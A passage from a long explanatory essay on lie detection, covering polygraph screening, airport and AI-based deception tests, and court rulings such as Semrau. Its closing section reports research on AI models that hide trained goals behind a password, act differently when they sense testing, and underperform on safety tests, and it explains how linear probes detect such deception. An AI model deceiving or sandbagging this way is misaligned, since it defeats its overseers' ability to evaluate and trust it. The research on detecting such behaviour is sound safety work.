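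Ames reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign intelligence service had ever "pitched" (tried to recruit) him. Asked to explain, he said he had taken part in pitches to potential sources himself, a recent defector might have made him known to the Soviets, and he was worried that someone would pitch him in Rome. The examiner concluded that Ames had voiced his worries, ran the questions again and passed him, describing him as "bright [and] direct", and the examiner's supervisors agreed.

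When the FBI reread Ames's polygraph charts in June 1993, it found that the examiner had never resolved his reaction to the question about recruitment. It also saw signs of deception about disclosing classified material. By then the CIA had passed Ames a second time, in 1991. *CIA Officials Are Criticized in Report on Ames Spy Case* (Los Angeles Times, 1994) reports that the CIA's inspector general later criticized the polygraph office for passing him both times despite some indications of deception.

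The FBI already suspected Ames when it reread his charts, which makes a suspicious reaction much easier to see. The examiner in 1986 was testing one of many officers who worked against the KGB, and any of them might have reacted to that question for the reasons Ames gave. His explanation was believable because it would have been true from almost anyone else. A defender of the polygraph could say that the examiner failed and the instrument worked, but an examiner who rejected such explanations would have flagged many loyal officers as well as Ames.

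### Deterrence, admissions and layers of security

Agencies can accept this arithmetic and still defend the tests, because a test may deter people from spying or lead them to admit things, and it is only one of several safeguards.

Ames's account provides some support for deterrence. He said he might not have decided to spy if he had known he would face a polygraph test the following year, and he recalled being "very anxious and tremendously worried" when he learned of it. This is one convicted spy's recollection, and he kept spying for years after the test. The Council thought deterrence was likely but was struck by how little research there was on it. Testing may also deter the wrong people, such as scientists who could easily work elsewhere and don't want to risk a false accusation.

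The evidence that polygraph tests prompt admissions is better. FAS reports that most of the Defense Department's screening tests are uneventful, but that many people volunteer damaging information when an examiner asks them to explain a reaction. British offenders also disclosed more when they faced a polygraph test. The security value of an admission depends on its content. An opinion article in Defense One (2025) describes strong applicants who volunteered minor security lapses, undeclared relationships or casual drug use from decades earlier. None of these would disqualify them, but they changed how the agency saw them. The Council found that agencies had never settled whether to judge the test by how well it finds major violators or by the number of admissions of any size. If they count all admissions, they can report excellent results without catching any spies.

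The third argument, about layers, is sound in principle, since two imperfect checks can together catch more than either alone. But the Council found essentially no evidence on what the polygraph adds to other methods, and no serious study of how to combine them. A layer can also weaken the others if officials relax once someone has passed. The CIA had another clue about Ames, his lavish spending, but failed to follow it up in 1990. That he had passed the polygraph earlier gave investigators no reason to hurry, though nobody can say whether it contributed to the failure.

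All three benefits depend on people believing in the test. The Council worried most about security officials believing in it, because they could then trust a passed test too much.

### Leak inquiries in 2025 and 2026

Presidents have long used polygraphs to investigate leaks to the press. Aftergood (2012), in *Polygraphs and Leaks*, recalls that Ronald Reagan ordered their use in 1983. The year before, tests on the Pentagon's 30-member Defense Resources Board had failed to find a leaker but had implicated John Tillson, the director of manpower management. The defense secretary cleared Tillson only after the reporter who had received the leak vouched for him.

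The second Trump administration has used polygraph tests widely. The Department of Homeland Security began using them in March 2025, and the FBI confirmed that it was testing staff to find the sources of leaks, according to The Post Millennial, citing the Washington Post. Salon (2025) reported that a Pentagon inquiry that year ended abruptly after Patrick Weaver, a senior adviser, complained to the White House that investigators had targeted him unfairly. Another aide, Ricky Buria, received an inconclusive result and later became a senior adviser to the defense secretary, according to The Spokesman-Review. In October, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) described a draft plan, not yet approved, for random polygraph tests at the Pentagon.

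The largest known round came in the summer of 2026, after journalists reported classified details of American weapons stockpiles during the war with Iran. TheWrap's *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (2026), citing the New York Times, reported that investigators gave polygraph tests to roughly 50 military officers and civilians on the Joint Staff in August. CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* (2026) reported that several dozen people took tests that summer, including heads of combatant commands, and that officials called the scale extremely rare. Two sources told CBS News that nobody failed the questions about leaking.

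A leak inquiry falls between screening and a criminal investigation. Investigators can ask about a definite event, and if only a few dozen people knew the secret, the chance that any one of them leaked it is far higher than the chance that a random employee is a spy. That makes the polygraph more useful here than in routine screening. A recognition test would be no better, because everyone with authorized access would recognize the secret details.

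Still, the reported result is not very reassuring. If one of 50 people tested was the leaker, and examiners used the first cutoff in the Council's example, which catches 80% of liars, they should have flagged about eight innocent people. If nobody failed, the examiners probably used a much more lenient cutoff, or accepted people's explanations as Ames's examiner did. Either way, a leaker would have had a good chance of passing. Brian O'Neill, who spent 27 years at the CIA, calls the tests "more theater than fact" in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* (2026).

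As of July 2026, the Pentagon was also preparing AI programs to estimate trustworthiness from people's words, voices and faces, according to *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026). When Sternstein's newspaper asked about criticism of these plans, the agency that vets people for security clearances replied that its polygraph modernization did not involve language models, the coding of facial movements or voice analysis. The agency did not mention other models that, according to declassified slides, researchers had been developing to find patterns of "deceptive speech".

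### Watching passengers at airports

The problem is even more extreme at airports, which have hundreds of millions of passengers a year and almost no terrorists. In 2007 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) launched a program in which behavior detection officers watched people waiting at checkpoints and sometimes chatted with them. The officers added up points for supposed signs of stress, fear or deception. They sent passengers with enough points to extra screening and referred those who still seemed suspicious to the police. By 2012 the TSA had about 3,000 of these officers at 176 airports.

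The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed the program in 2013, after the TSA had spent about $900 million on it. The auditors concluded from four analyses of more than 400 studies that people who judge deception from behavior do no better than chance, or only slightly better. This agrees with the 54% average that Bond and DePaulo found, and airport officers usually have even less information than the judges in those experiments.

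The auditors also found that the officers did not apply a common standard. Some referred nobody for extra screening in 160 hours of work, while others referred as many as 26 people. At 49 airports over two years, officers made about 61,000 referrals. About 8,700 of these went on to the police, and 365, or 0.6% of all referrals, ended in an arrest, for reasons such as outstanding warrants, suspected drugs and false documents.

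The Department of Homeland Security reported in 2011 that the program's officers were about nine times as likely as random selection to identify a "high-risk" traveler. But the officers in the study knew which passengers they had picked for their behavior and which had been picked at random, so they could have treated the two groups differently. The study also had to use outcomes such as arrests, because there were no terrorists to count. Officers may well be able to spot a nervous drug courier in a line, but that is little evidence that they could spot a trained attacker who expects to be watched.

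The auditors recommended limiting the program's funding, and the department disagreed. The TSA later cut its list to 36 behaviors and cited 178 sources to support them. In 2017 the auditors found that only three of these sources provided valid evidence for the behaviors they were cited to support, and that 28 of the 36 behaviors had no valid evidence. Most of the sources did not report original research. By then the TSA was merging the specialist officers into its ordinary screening staff.

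### Automated tests for borders and employers

A computer would at least apply the same standard to everyone. iBorderCtrl, a research project with €4.5 million of European Union funding, used a program to question volunteers at borders in Greece, Hungary and Latvia and analyze their faces for signs of lying. The technology came from Silent Talker, a system that researchers at Manchester Metropolitan University had been developing since the early 2000s, according to MIT Technology Review's *Lie detectors have always been suspect. AI has made the problem worse* (2020).

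Silent Talker tracks about 40 features, such as blink rate and head angle, and looks for combinations that match those of liars in its training data. James O'Shea, one of its developers, said the system had no working model of deception and didn't need one: "We let the AI figure it out." A program trained this way can be accurate only for people and situations like those in its data. The training group for a 2018 paper had 32 people, with twice as many men as women and no Black or Hispanic participants. Janet Rothwell, who helped build the early system, said it never exceeded 80% accuracy while she worked on it and failed altogether when people wore glasses.

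Even 80% would be far too low for a border. If one traveler in 1,000 were lying about something serious, a program that correctly classified 80% of liars and 80% of honest travelers would flag 250 honest people for every liar it caught. The European Commission first promoted iBorderCtrl as a way to speed up crossings. After protests from activists and a member of the European Parliament, it described the project as purely theoretical research.

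American projects have had similar trouble. The Department of Homeland Security tried to build a system to detect criminal tendencies from eye and body movements, but gave up in 2011 after disagreements over whether to rely on "micro-expressions", brief facial movements that supposedly reveal hidden feelings. Researchers at the University of Arizona developed AVATAR, a kiosk that analyzed faces, posture and voices, and tested it in airports. Their company claims the kiosk is about 85% accurate, but no independent team had replicated that result when MIT Technology Review investigated.

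EyeDetect, from the Utah company Converus, measures how much a person's pupils widen, on the theory that lying takes extra mental effort. Police departments in Salt Lake City and in Columbus, Georgia, have used it to screen job applicants. Converus cites studies of up to 150 people in which it was about 85% accurate. If 5% of applicants were lying about something important, a test that correctly identified 85% of the liars and 85% of the truthful applicants would be wrong about roughly three of every four people it flagged. Honts, who defends the polygraph and sat on the company's advisory board, said he would be reluctant to use EyeDetect in real cases until other laboratories had repeated the results.

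One company, Neuro-ID, has checked its flags against what happened later. It scores people by how they type and move the mouse while filling in online forms. In a test on 20,000 applications to a shopping website, fewer than half of the applicants with the lowest scores turned out to be fraudulent. That may be accurate enough for a shop that responds by asking for another document, but it would be a poor basis for turning someone down for a job.

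No brain-based test is known to have entered routine security screening, although the companies that sold fMRI scans offered them for hiring and national security. The Council saw promise in brain measures but did not expect them to replace the polygraph for screening in the near term. Pentagon offices have continued to look for new devices. The Intercept (2015) describes one that was to be worn on the head but measured pupils, skin moisture and heartbeat rather than brain activity. A brain scan would also flag mostly innocent people. In the Council's example of 10,000 employees, a test as accurate as fMRI recognition tests have been in the laboratory would flag eight or nine spies and about 800 innocent people. The examiner would also first need to know what secret to ask about.

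### What the law allows

By the 1970s, millions of American workers in private companies were taking regular polygraph tests. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 stopped most of this testing, largely because of doubts about whether it worked for screening, as the National Research Council notes. Private employers may still test some people in sensitive jobs, such as armed guards and pharmaceutical distributors, and some employees they suspect of theft or fraud. The law also covers voice-stress analyzers and similar devices. McDonald's, FedEx, IHOP, Best Western and Sheraton used EyeDetect in Panama and Guatemala in ways that would have been illegal in the United States, according to MIT Technology Review.

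The Act does not apply to federal, state or local governments. If accuracy were the only consideration, it would make more sense to exempt private employers instead, since dishonest cashiers are surely more common than spies. The usual justification for exempting governments is that a spy can do far more harm. That would be a good reason to accept many false alarms in order to catch more spies, but agencies that flag only 3% of their staff are not doing this.

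The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems that police, border or immigration authorities use "as polygraphs or similar tools" as high-risk. The Act allows such systems if other laws permit them, but requires their developers to manage risks, document how the system works, test its accuracy and allow for human oversight. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

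A separate rule, in force since February 2025, forbids employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. This seems to rule out a lie detector that measures signs of fear, though the makers of one that measures mental effort might argue that it doesn't infer emotion. An ordinary polygraph that an examiner scores by hand falls outside the Act because it involves no AI. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. If American agencies were in Europe, this exclusion would cover most of their screening.

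## Why courts exclude the machines and trust the jury

American security agencies can make their staff take polygraph tests, but American juries almost never hear the results. Judges have kept lie detectors out of most trials for about a century, and the rule they relied on for seventy years came from a lie-detector case.

### From Frye to Daubert

James Frye confessed to murdering a doctor in Washington, D.C., and then retracted it. William Marston measured Frye's blood pressure while questioning him in jail and concluded that his denial was truthful. The trial judge refused to let Marston testify, and the jury convicted Frye. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), an appeals court agreed with the judge. It held that an expert could rely on a scientific method only if the method had gained "general acceptance" in its field, and Marston's test had not.

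Most American courts used this standard until 1993, when the Supreme Court decided *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a lawsuit over whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. Federal trial judges now have to decide for themselves whether a method is reliable. They usually consider five factors:

1. whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
2. whether researchers have published it in peer-reviewed journals
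3. its known or potential error rate
4. whether standards control how people use it
5. whether scientists in the field generally accept it

Some states, including New York, still use the *Frye* standard.

*Daubert* interpreted Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires expert testimony to help the jury, rest on sufficient facts, and apply reliable methods reliably to the case. Since 2023 the rule has also said that whoever offers the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that many courts had been leaving these questions to jurors. The amendment also stresses that experts must not claim more than their method can support. An expert whose studies show that a brain pattern is somewhat more common during lies should not tell a jury that the defendant is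 honest.

Even if evidence satisfies Rule 702, a judge can exclude it under Rule 403 if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as proof.

The National Academies guide for judges warns against accepting a brain scan as evidence just because the scanner is respected. More than 12,000 published papers use fMRI, but only twenty or thirty concern deception, and many of those report conflicting patterns of brain activity. The guide says that inconsistent findings may weaken the case for a method, even if there are many of them. A company also can't rely on a published study to support its own method if it keeps the details of that method secret.

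### Three scans of one defendant

*United States v. Semrau* was the first American criminal case in which a court ruled on fMRI lie detection. Stranch (2012) sets out the facts in *United States v. Lorne Semrau*, her opinion for the federal appeals court.

Lorne Semrau, a psychologist, owned two companies that sent psychiatrists to nursing homes in Tennessee and Mississippi. The psychiatrists marked a code for each visit, and the companies billed public health insurance programs. One psychiatrist, who normally spent six to eight minutes with a patient, marked code 90862. In July 2003 Medicare cut its Mississippi payment for that code from $37 to $23. Twenty days later, one of Semrau's companies began billing Mississippi visits under code 99312, which paid $45 and was typically for 25 minutes of work. Prosecutors charged Semrau with 60 counts of health care fraud and 12 of money laundering.

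Semrau said that the codes were confusing and that he had acted in good faith on advice from an insurer's telephone line. *Brain Scans as Evidence* (Jones and Shen, 2011) reports that his lawyer told the court the case would "boil down almost totally" to whether Semrau was telling the truth about what he had been thinking. In late 2009 the lawyer contacted Steven Laken, the head of Cephos, who agreed to test Semrau and to testify without charge.

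In the scanner, Semrau saw questions such as "Did you bill CPT Code 99312 to cheat or defraud Medicare?" Each came with an instruction to lie or to tell the truth. Cephos compared activity in three brain regions under the two instructions. If the regions were more active when he was told to lie, the company counted his denials as true.

Under this design, a guilty man gives his usual denial when told to tell the truth and, if he follows instructions, confesses when told to lie. The test can expose him only if the false denial takes more effort than the true confession, even after he has repeated the denial for years. Laken acknowledged that nobody had studied such long-term lies.

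Laken carried out the first two scans on the morning of December 30, 2009. The first was about the billing codes, and its result was "not deceptive". The second was about a separate accusation, that Semrau had knowingly charged extra for tests of patients' involuntary movements, and its result was "being deceptive". Semrau had complained that he was very tired and had trouble reading the questions, so Laken offered to repeat the second scan with shorter questions. Semrau took this third scan on the evening of January 12, 2010, and the result was "not deceptive". Laken set the second scan aside, although he conceded that Semrau had also mentioned fatigue after the first scan, and that fatigue could have made that result inaccurate too.

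Laken also discounted the second scan because, he testified, the method had correctly cleared only 6% of truth-tellers in one 2009 study. His report concluded from this that a "deceptive" result for someone who claims to be truthful is right only 6% of the time. Peter Imrey, a statistician who testified for the prosecution, called the inference mathematically wrong, and it does confuse specificity with predictive value. If a test flags every liar and 94% of truth-tellers, and half of the people tested are lying, a flag is right about 52% of the time, which makes it almost worthless as evidence of lying but doesn't make it evidence of honesty.

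The 6% figure also makes the favorable results hard to explain. If honest people pass a scan only 6% of the time, and the scans are independent, an honest man would pass both the first and third scans about once in 280 attempts. Laken's report nevertheless described the third result as "100% accurate". It's more likely that Laken's error rates did not apply to this test at all, as Imrey told the court.

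### What the judge found

Magistrate Judge Tu Pham held a two-day hearing in May 2010, because the trial judge had a scheduling conflict. Laken testified for the defense. Imrey and the neuroscientist Marcus Raichle testified for the prosecution. Pham recommended excluding the scans, for reasons that Stanford Law School's *fMRI Lie Detection Fails Its First Hearing on Reliability* summarizes:

| Factor | Finding | Reason |
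|---|---|---|
| Testing | Met | Researchers could test the method and had tested it in laboratories |
| Peer review | Met | Journals had published several studies, some of them by Laken |
| Error rate | Not met | Nobody knew the error rate in real cases |
| Standards | Not met | The field had none, and the third scan departed from Cephos's own plan |
| General acceptance | Not met | Published articles, including Laken's own, said the method was not ready |

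On the error rate, Laken first cited studies with 86% to 97% accuracy, then conceded under cross-examination that accuracy had fallen to 71% in the staged sabotage experiment, and was only 58% for the sabotage itself. The volunteers in his studies were 18 to 50 years old, while Semrau was 63. Pham also wondered whether a fourth scan would have shown Semrau to be deceptive again.

Pham also found three reasons to exclude the evidence under Rule 403. First, the defense had arranged the tests without telling the prosecution, so Semrau risked nothing. Laken testified that nobody would have released the results if they had been unfavorable. Second, evidence used only to make a witness more believable can be highly prejudicial when the verdict depends on who is believed. Third, the results would have been little help to a jury deciding dozens of separate charges, because Cephos could say only that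 Semrau had been truthful overall. Laken admitted that Semrau might have lied in answer to some of the most important questions.

The trial judge adopted the recommendation. After a twelve-day trial, the jury convicted Semrau on three counts of fraud, all concerning the billing codes, about which the first scan had found him truthful. It acquitted him on the remaining counts, including every charge about the movement tests, about which the second scan had found him deceptive. We can't tell from this whether the scans or the jury got it wrong because, as Stranch noted, only Semrau knows whether he was lying.

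Jones and Shen considered Pham's report thorough and correct. Jones, who attended the hearing, disclosed that both prosecution witnesses were colleagues from a research project. The Stanford center that published the summary had also given the prosecutor information. But *More on Semrau* (2012), which is more critical of the courts' reasoning, comes to the same conclusion. It objects that being testable proves very little, since one can also test the theory that the moon will turn into green cheese in 2075. Publication also proves little unless the judge looks at what the studies found. The article adds that the courts conflated two different problems, the lack of realistic experiments and the lack of standards for running the test.

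*More on Semrau* compares brain scans with fingerprints. A fingerprint looks the same whether someone leaves it in a laboratory or at a murder scene, so laboratory studies can show that prints contain information an examiner can use. But brain activity may change when the person faces prison. Without an accepted theory of what the scanner is detecting, researchers have no good reason to assume that a pattern from a low-stakes experiment will also appear in a criminal case. This is the problem of construct validity again, and here it affected the admission of evidence.

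### The appeal and the cases since

In September 2012 the appeals court unanimously upheld Semrau's conviction and the exclusion of the scans. The judges considered only whether the trial court had abused its discretion, and they could not consider studies published after the hearing. Their ruling left open whether fMRI lie detection could be admitted in the future. In a footnote, Stranch called the prospect of such evidence "undoubtedly intriguing and, perhaps, a little scary". Laken had told the court, "I would subject myself to this over a jury any day", and Stranch wrote that a judge might one day agree with him.

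Two state courts also rejected brain scans. In *Wilson v. Corestaff Services* (2010), a woman in Brooklyn claimed that a company had retaliated against her for reporting sexual harassment. She offered a Cephos report to show that her main witness was truthful. The judge held no hearing and called no experts. New York's version of the *Frye* standard required him to ask first whether ordinary jurors could judge the matter for themselves. He decided that they could judge credibility, a reason that would exclude even a very accurate lie detector. He added that scientists did not accept the scans as reliable.

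The other case was Gary Smith's 2012 murder trial in Maryland. Smith, a former soldier, said that his roommate had shot himself, and he offered a scan from No Lie MRI as evidence. After three days of hearings, the judge excluded the scan because the experts, whom he called "brilliant people," did not agree.

According to the National Academies guide published in 2025, no court is known to have admitted fMRI lie detection, and there have been no reported attempts to introduce it since 2012. Laken told the *Semrau* court that he had once presented such testimony in South Carolina, in a challenge to an earlier conviction. But it's unclear what use that court made of it, and nobody seems to have contested its admission. Cephos stopped offering scans some time after 2012, so lawyers may have had fewer to present. The lack of recent attempts therefore doesn't mean that judges have examined newer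 research and rejected it.

### How courts treat other tests

The leading American decision on the polygraph is *United States v. Scheffer* (1998). Edward Scheffer, an airman, denied using drugs and passed an Air Force polygraph test, but his urine sample contained methamphetamine. Military rules banned all polygraph evidence, so he could not tell the jury at his court-martial about the result. Scheffer argued that this violated his right to present a defense. The Supreme Court upheld the ban, and eight of the nine justices agreed that doubts about the polygraph's reliability were enough to justify it.

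Justice Clarence Thomas also wrote that "the jury is the lie detector" and that the ban protected its role. Only three other justices joined that part of his opinion. This objection would remain even if research showed that a future technology was reliable, because it rests on the jury's role in judging credibility.

New Mexico is the only American state that generally admits polygraph evidence. Several other jurisdictions allow it if both sides agreed before the test, or to support or challenge a witness's testimony. An agreement makes the test fairer but not more accurate, and the National Academies guide raises the question of whether a court would also accept a fortune-telling toy if both sides agreed to it. The usual rules of evidence don't apply to federal sentencing, and one federal appeals court has held that a defendant facing the death penalty had a right to present polygraph results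 as a reason for mercy.

Canada's Supreme Court excluded the polygraph in 1987 partly because of an old rule against "oath-helping", which means calling a witness only to say that another witness is believable. As in the New York ruling, this reasoning doesn't depend on how accurate the test is.

Tests of recognition have got a little further in court than tests of lying. Terry Harrington, who was serving a life sentence in Iowa for a 1977 murder, took Lawrence Farwell's recognition test, called brain fingerprinting, to support his claim of innocence. A judge admitted the evidence at a hearing in 2001 but denied Harrington a new trial. Iowa's Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2003 because prosecutors had withheld police reports about another suspect, and it took no position on the brain test.

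In June 2008 a court in Pune, India, convicted a woman of murder partly on the basis of an EEG method called the Brain Electrical Oscillation Signature. Its inventor says it can distinguish remembering an experience from merely knowing about it. Two years later, in *Selvi v. Karnataka*, India's Supreme Court ruled that the police may not force anyone to undergo brain tests, polygraph tests or questioning while drugged. The court held that compulsion violates the right to silence and the right to personal liberty, which includes privacy.

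That ruling protects suspects even from an accurate test. American courts have not yet had to decide whether a compulsory brain test is more like a blood sample, which the government can demand, or testimony, which it generally can't force a suspect to give against himself. The National Academies guide suggests that the answer may depend on whether the suspect has to answer questions, even silently. If so, a recognition test would be harder to classify as testimony, because the brain responds to a picture whether or not the person wants to communicate.

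Germany's Federal Court of Justice banned the polygraph from criminal trials in 1954 as a violation of human dignity. In 1998 the court dropped that objection for defendants who volunteered, but it ruled that the comparison question test was completely unsuitable as evidence. It also rejected the concealed information test for defendants who had already learned the details of the crime from the proceedings.

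Yet German courts regularly accept statement analysis by psychologists, particularly in cases that depend on one person's word. In 1999 the same court set standards for this work. The psychologist must first assume that the statement is untrue and consider how it could have arisen, for example through invention or suggestion. The psychologist may conclude that the statement is probably based on experience only if none of these explanations fits the evidence.

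On laboratory accuracy alone, it's hard to justify accepting statement analysis, which is about 70% accurate, while excluding the polygraph. A better reason for the distinction is that the judges can read the same transcript as the psychologist and check each step of the reasoning. They can't do that with a polygraph score, let alone a pattern of brain activity across thousands of voxels.

### A federal rule for AI evidence

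Rule 702 covers experts, so a lawyer might try to avoid it by offering a computer's output without an expert. For example, a police technician could run a recorded interview through a lie-detection program and read out the result without knowing how the program works. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. It would have required "machine-generated" evidence to meet Rule 702's standards whenever that evidence replaced an expert's opinion.

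The committee responsible for the proposal met on May 7, 2026, and recommended no action for the time being, according to its chair, Furman. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, and some thought no problem yet existed. The committee has redrafted the rule to cover only artificial intelligence. Under the new draft, a party would have to give notice and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result. That explanation might be difficult for Silent Talker's developers, because their program learned the signs of lying by itself.

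The Advisory Committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are slowly moving toward shelving the project. For now, a judge who wanted to exclude evidence from an AI lie detector offered without an expert would have to rely mainly on Rule 403 and the general rules on relevance and authenticity.

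### Schauer's case for weak science

Frederick Schauer, a law professor at the University of Virginia, challenged the exclusion of lie detectors in *Can Bad Science Be Good Evidence?* (2010). When a judge excludes one, jurors still have to decide who is lying, and they do so by watching witnesses and trusting their intuition. Since untrained people judge lies correctly only about 54% of the time, Schauer argued, courts may be rejecting weak evidence in favor of something weaker. Jones and Shen agree that courts should ask whether a technique is meaningfully better than the next best alternative, even if it falls short of scientific standards.

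Schauer also pointed out that a defendant can make do with much weaker evidence than a prosecutor, because he only has to raise a reasonable doubt. Suppose the other evidence makes it 95% likely that a man is guilty. He then passes a test that 80% of innocent people and 10% of guilty people pass. His odds of guilt fall from 19:1 to about 2.4:1, or a probability of about 70%. Few people would want to convict at 70%, even though a test with these error rates would be far too weak to convict anyone by itself.

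This is a strong argument against demanding near-perfect accuracy, but it depends on knowing the error rates, which nobody did in *Semrau*. If guilty people pass nearly as often as innocent ones, a pass should hardly change the probability of guilt, and a jury told to treat it as useful evidence would be worse off. Jones and Shen accepted Schauer's comparison and still thought Pham was right to exclude the scans.

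The comparison with the 54% figure is also somewhat unfair to jurors. Unlike the people in those experiments, jurors see documents, hear other witnesses and watch lawyers cross-examine them. In *Semrau*, they could compare the defendant's claim of good faith with the dates on which his company changed its codes. The value of a scan depends on how much it would add to this evidence, which no study has measured.

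One-sided testing is a more specific problem. If a defendant can take a test in private, he can repeat it until he passes and then tell the court about that result alone. With the same error rates as before, and assuming that each test is independent of the others, hidden attempts would have this effect:

| Maximum number of attempts | Innocent people who pass at least once | Guilty people who pass at least once | Chance of guilt after a reported pass |
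|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 70% |
| 3 | 99% | 27% | 84% |
| 10 | Nearly 100% | 65% | 93% |

If the defense could have tried the test ten times, a reported pass gives the jury almost no information. Courts could fix much of this problem by requiring the defense to announce a test beforehand and let the prosecution take part. A federal appeals court in Atlanta set similar conditions for some polygraph evidence in 1989. One-sided testing was therefore a good reason to exclude Semrau's scans, but not to exclude all scans.

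The extra court time is harder to avoid. The hearing on Semrau's scans took two days and the one in Maryland took three. Jurors would need much of the same explanation, and each side would want its own expert. The National Academies guide also raises the questions of whether each side could run its own tests, who would pay for them, and whether jurors could hold a refusal against someone. A very accurate test might save time overall by persuading more people to settle or plead guilty, but a mediocre one would give the court a second dispute to resolve.

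If the goal is to get the facts right, the argument from the jury's role is the weakest of the four. It is unnecessary when a test is unreliable, since judges would exclude the test anyway, and when a test is accurate, it keeps useful information from the jury. Its defenders can reply that verdicts also need public legitimacy, and that people may not accept a conviction if a machine's result in effect determined whom the jury believed. That concern is reasonable, but it supports limiting how juries use such evidence at least as well as it supports a complete ban.

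### Whether jurors would believe the scanner

Much of the case for exclusion rests on the fear that jurors would give a scan too much weight, but the evidence for this is mixed. The National Academies guide cites two experiments from 2008 for the claim that people overestimate neuroscience. In one, Deena Weisberg and colleagues found that non-experts were more satisfied with bad explanations of human behavior when these included irrelevant facts about the brain. In the other, David McCabe and Alan Castel found that readers thought the reasoning in an article was better when a brain image accompanied it. Neither experiment involved a trial. In 2011, Nicholas Schweitzer and colleagues showed brain images to mock jurors in cases that depended on the defendant's mental state, and the images did not affect their decisions.

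In 2011, McCabe, Castel and Matthew Rhodes tested how lie-detection evidence affects verdicts. Students read a summary of a murder trial, and some also read that a lie-detection test had found the defendant's denial false. The students convicted more often when the test was an fMRI scan than when it was a polygraph or a thermal image of the face, or when there was no test. But when a lawyer's cross-examination challenged the scan's validity, convictions fell to about the same level as with no test.

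This suggests that the danger is real but that an ordinary part of a trial can reduce it. The experiment was limited, though, because the students read a summary alone instead of listening to experts for hours and then discussing the case with other jurors. The scan also counted against the defendant, whereas Semrau and Smith both offered scans in their own defense. Jurors might be more suspicious of a result that helps a defendant.

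A more basic limitation is that an experiment on persuasion can't show whether jurors were wrong to be persuaded. To find out, researchers could record interviews with people who had or had not committed a staged theft, so that they knew who was guilty. Mock juries would watch the interviews along with the other evidence, and some would also hear a test result, its error rates and a cross-examination. The researchers would vary the test's accuracy. If half the suspects are guilty, a flag from a test as poor as the sabotage scan should raise the probability of guilt from 50% to only 60%, while a flag from a test with 86% sensitivity and 92% specificity should raise it to about 91%.

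If juries that heard the results reached more correct verdicts, and gave the better test much more weight than the poor one, judges would have little reason to exclude such evidence for fear that it would unduly influence juries. If juries relied equally on both tests, the judges' caution would be justified, even for a method that is usually right. Either way, a lawyer would still need the method's error rate in real cases, which is missing, to satisfy Rule 702.

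## The case for reading deception inside AI models

Companies that develop AI language models face a problem much like the jury's. Before they release a model, they test how it behaves and question it about its goals. A capable model with a goal its developers didn't intend could give honest-looking answers, pass every test and pursue the goal after release. FAR.AI's deception team gave a small demonstration in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026). They trained a model to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answered a physics question, and to deny having that goal unless the questioner gave a password. When another AI model interrogated it without the password, the interrogator got only convincing denials.

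Further training may not solve the problem. If developers reward answers that look honest, a convincing lie earns the same reward as the truth, so a model may learn to appear honest without being honest. In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access*, Apollo Research (2026) warns that safety training can stop a model from expressing a bad goal without removing the goal itself.

Models also sometimes behave better because they recognize that they are being tested. When Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model to remove passages speculating that it was in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. A model's text doesn't always reveal such awareness. Anthropic found signs of it in the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model 6.5% of the time, but the model's text mentioned it only 0.8% of the time.

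### How to build a probe

Researchers therefore look for signs of deception in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through dozens of layers of calculation. Each layer produces thousands of these numbers for every token. A probe is a simple classifier that learns which patterns in the activations go with deception.

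Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research developed the best-known version in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, explain how to train it:

1. The researcher collects a few hundred simple statements, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
2. The model processes each statement twice, as if it were the model's own reply. One copy follows an instruction to pretend to be an honest person, the other an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive person.
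3. The researcher records the activations for each token at one layer, leaving out the last five tokens. The probe then sees "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the statement true or false.
4. A standard statistical method, logistic regression, finds the weights that best separate the honest copies from the deceptive ones.

The words are the same in both copies, so the probe has to rely on how the instruction changed the model's processing of them. To set a threshold, the researcher runs the probe on ordinary conversations unrelated to deception and picks the score that only 1% of them exceed.

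For a token with activations **h**, the probe computes:

score = **w** · **h** + *b*

Here **w** is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, as in the formula for Lee's brain-scan classifier. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−score).

Suppose a layer had only three numbers per token, with **w** = (0.8, −0.5, 1.0) and *b* = −1. A token with activations (2, −1, 0.5) scores 1.6 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.6, which converts to a probability of 83%. If the reply's other two tokens score 0.9 and 1.1, its average is 1.2. If 10 of 1,000 ordinary conversations average more than 1.0, the threshold is 1.0 and the probe flags the reply. The 83% is not the chance that the model is lying, because half of the training examples were deceptive and real conversations may contain very few lies.

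### A strong result and its correction

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in situations very unlike the training sentences. In some, the model concealed insider trading, and in others it deliberately did badly on safety tests, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026). The probe's AUC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

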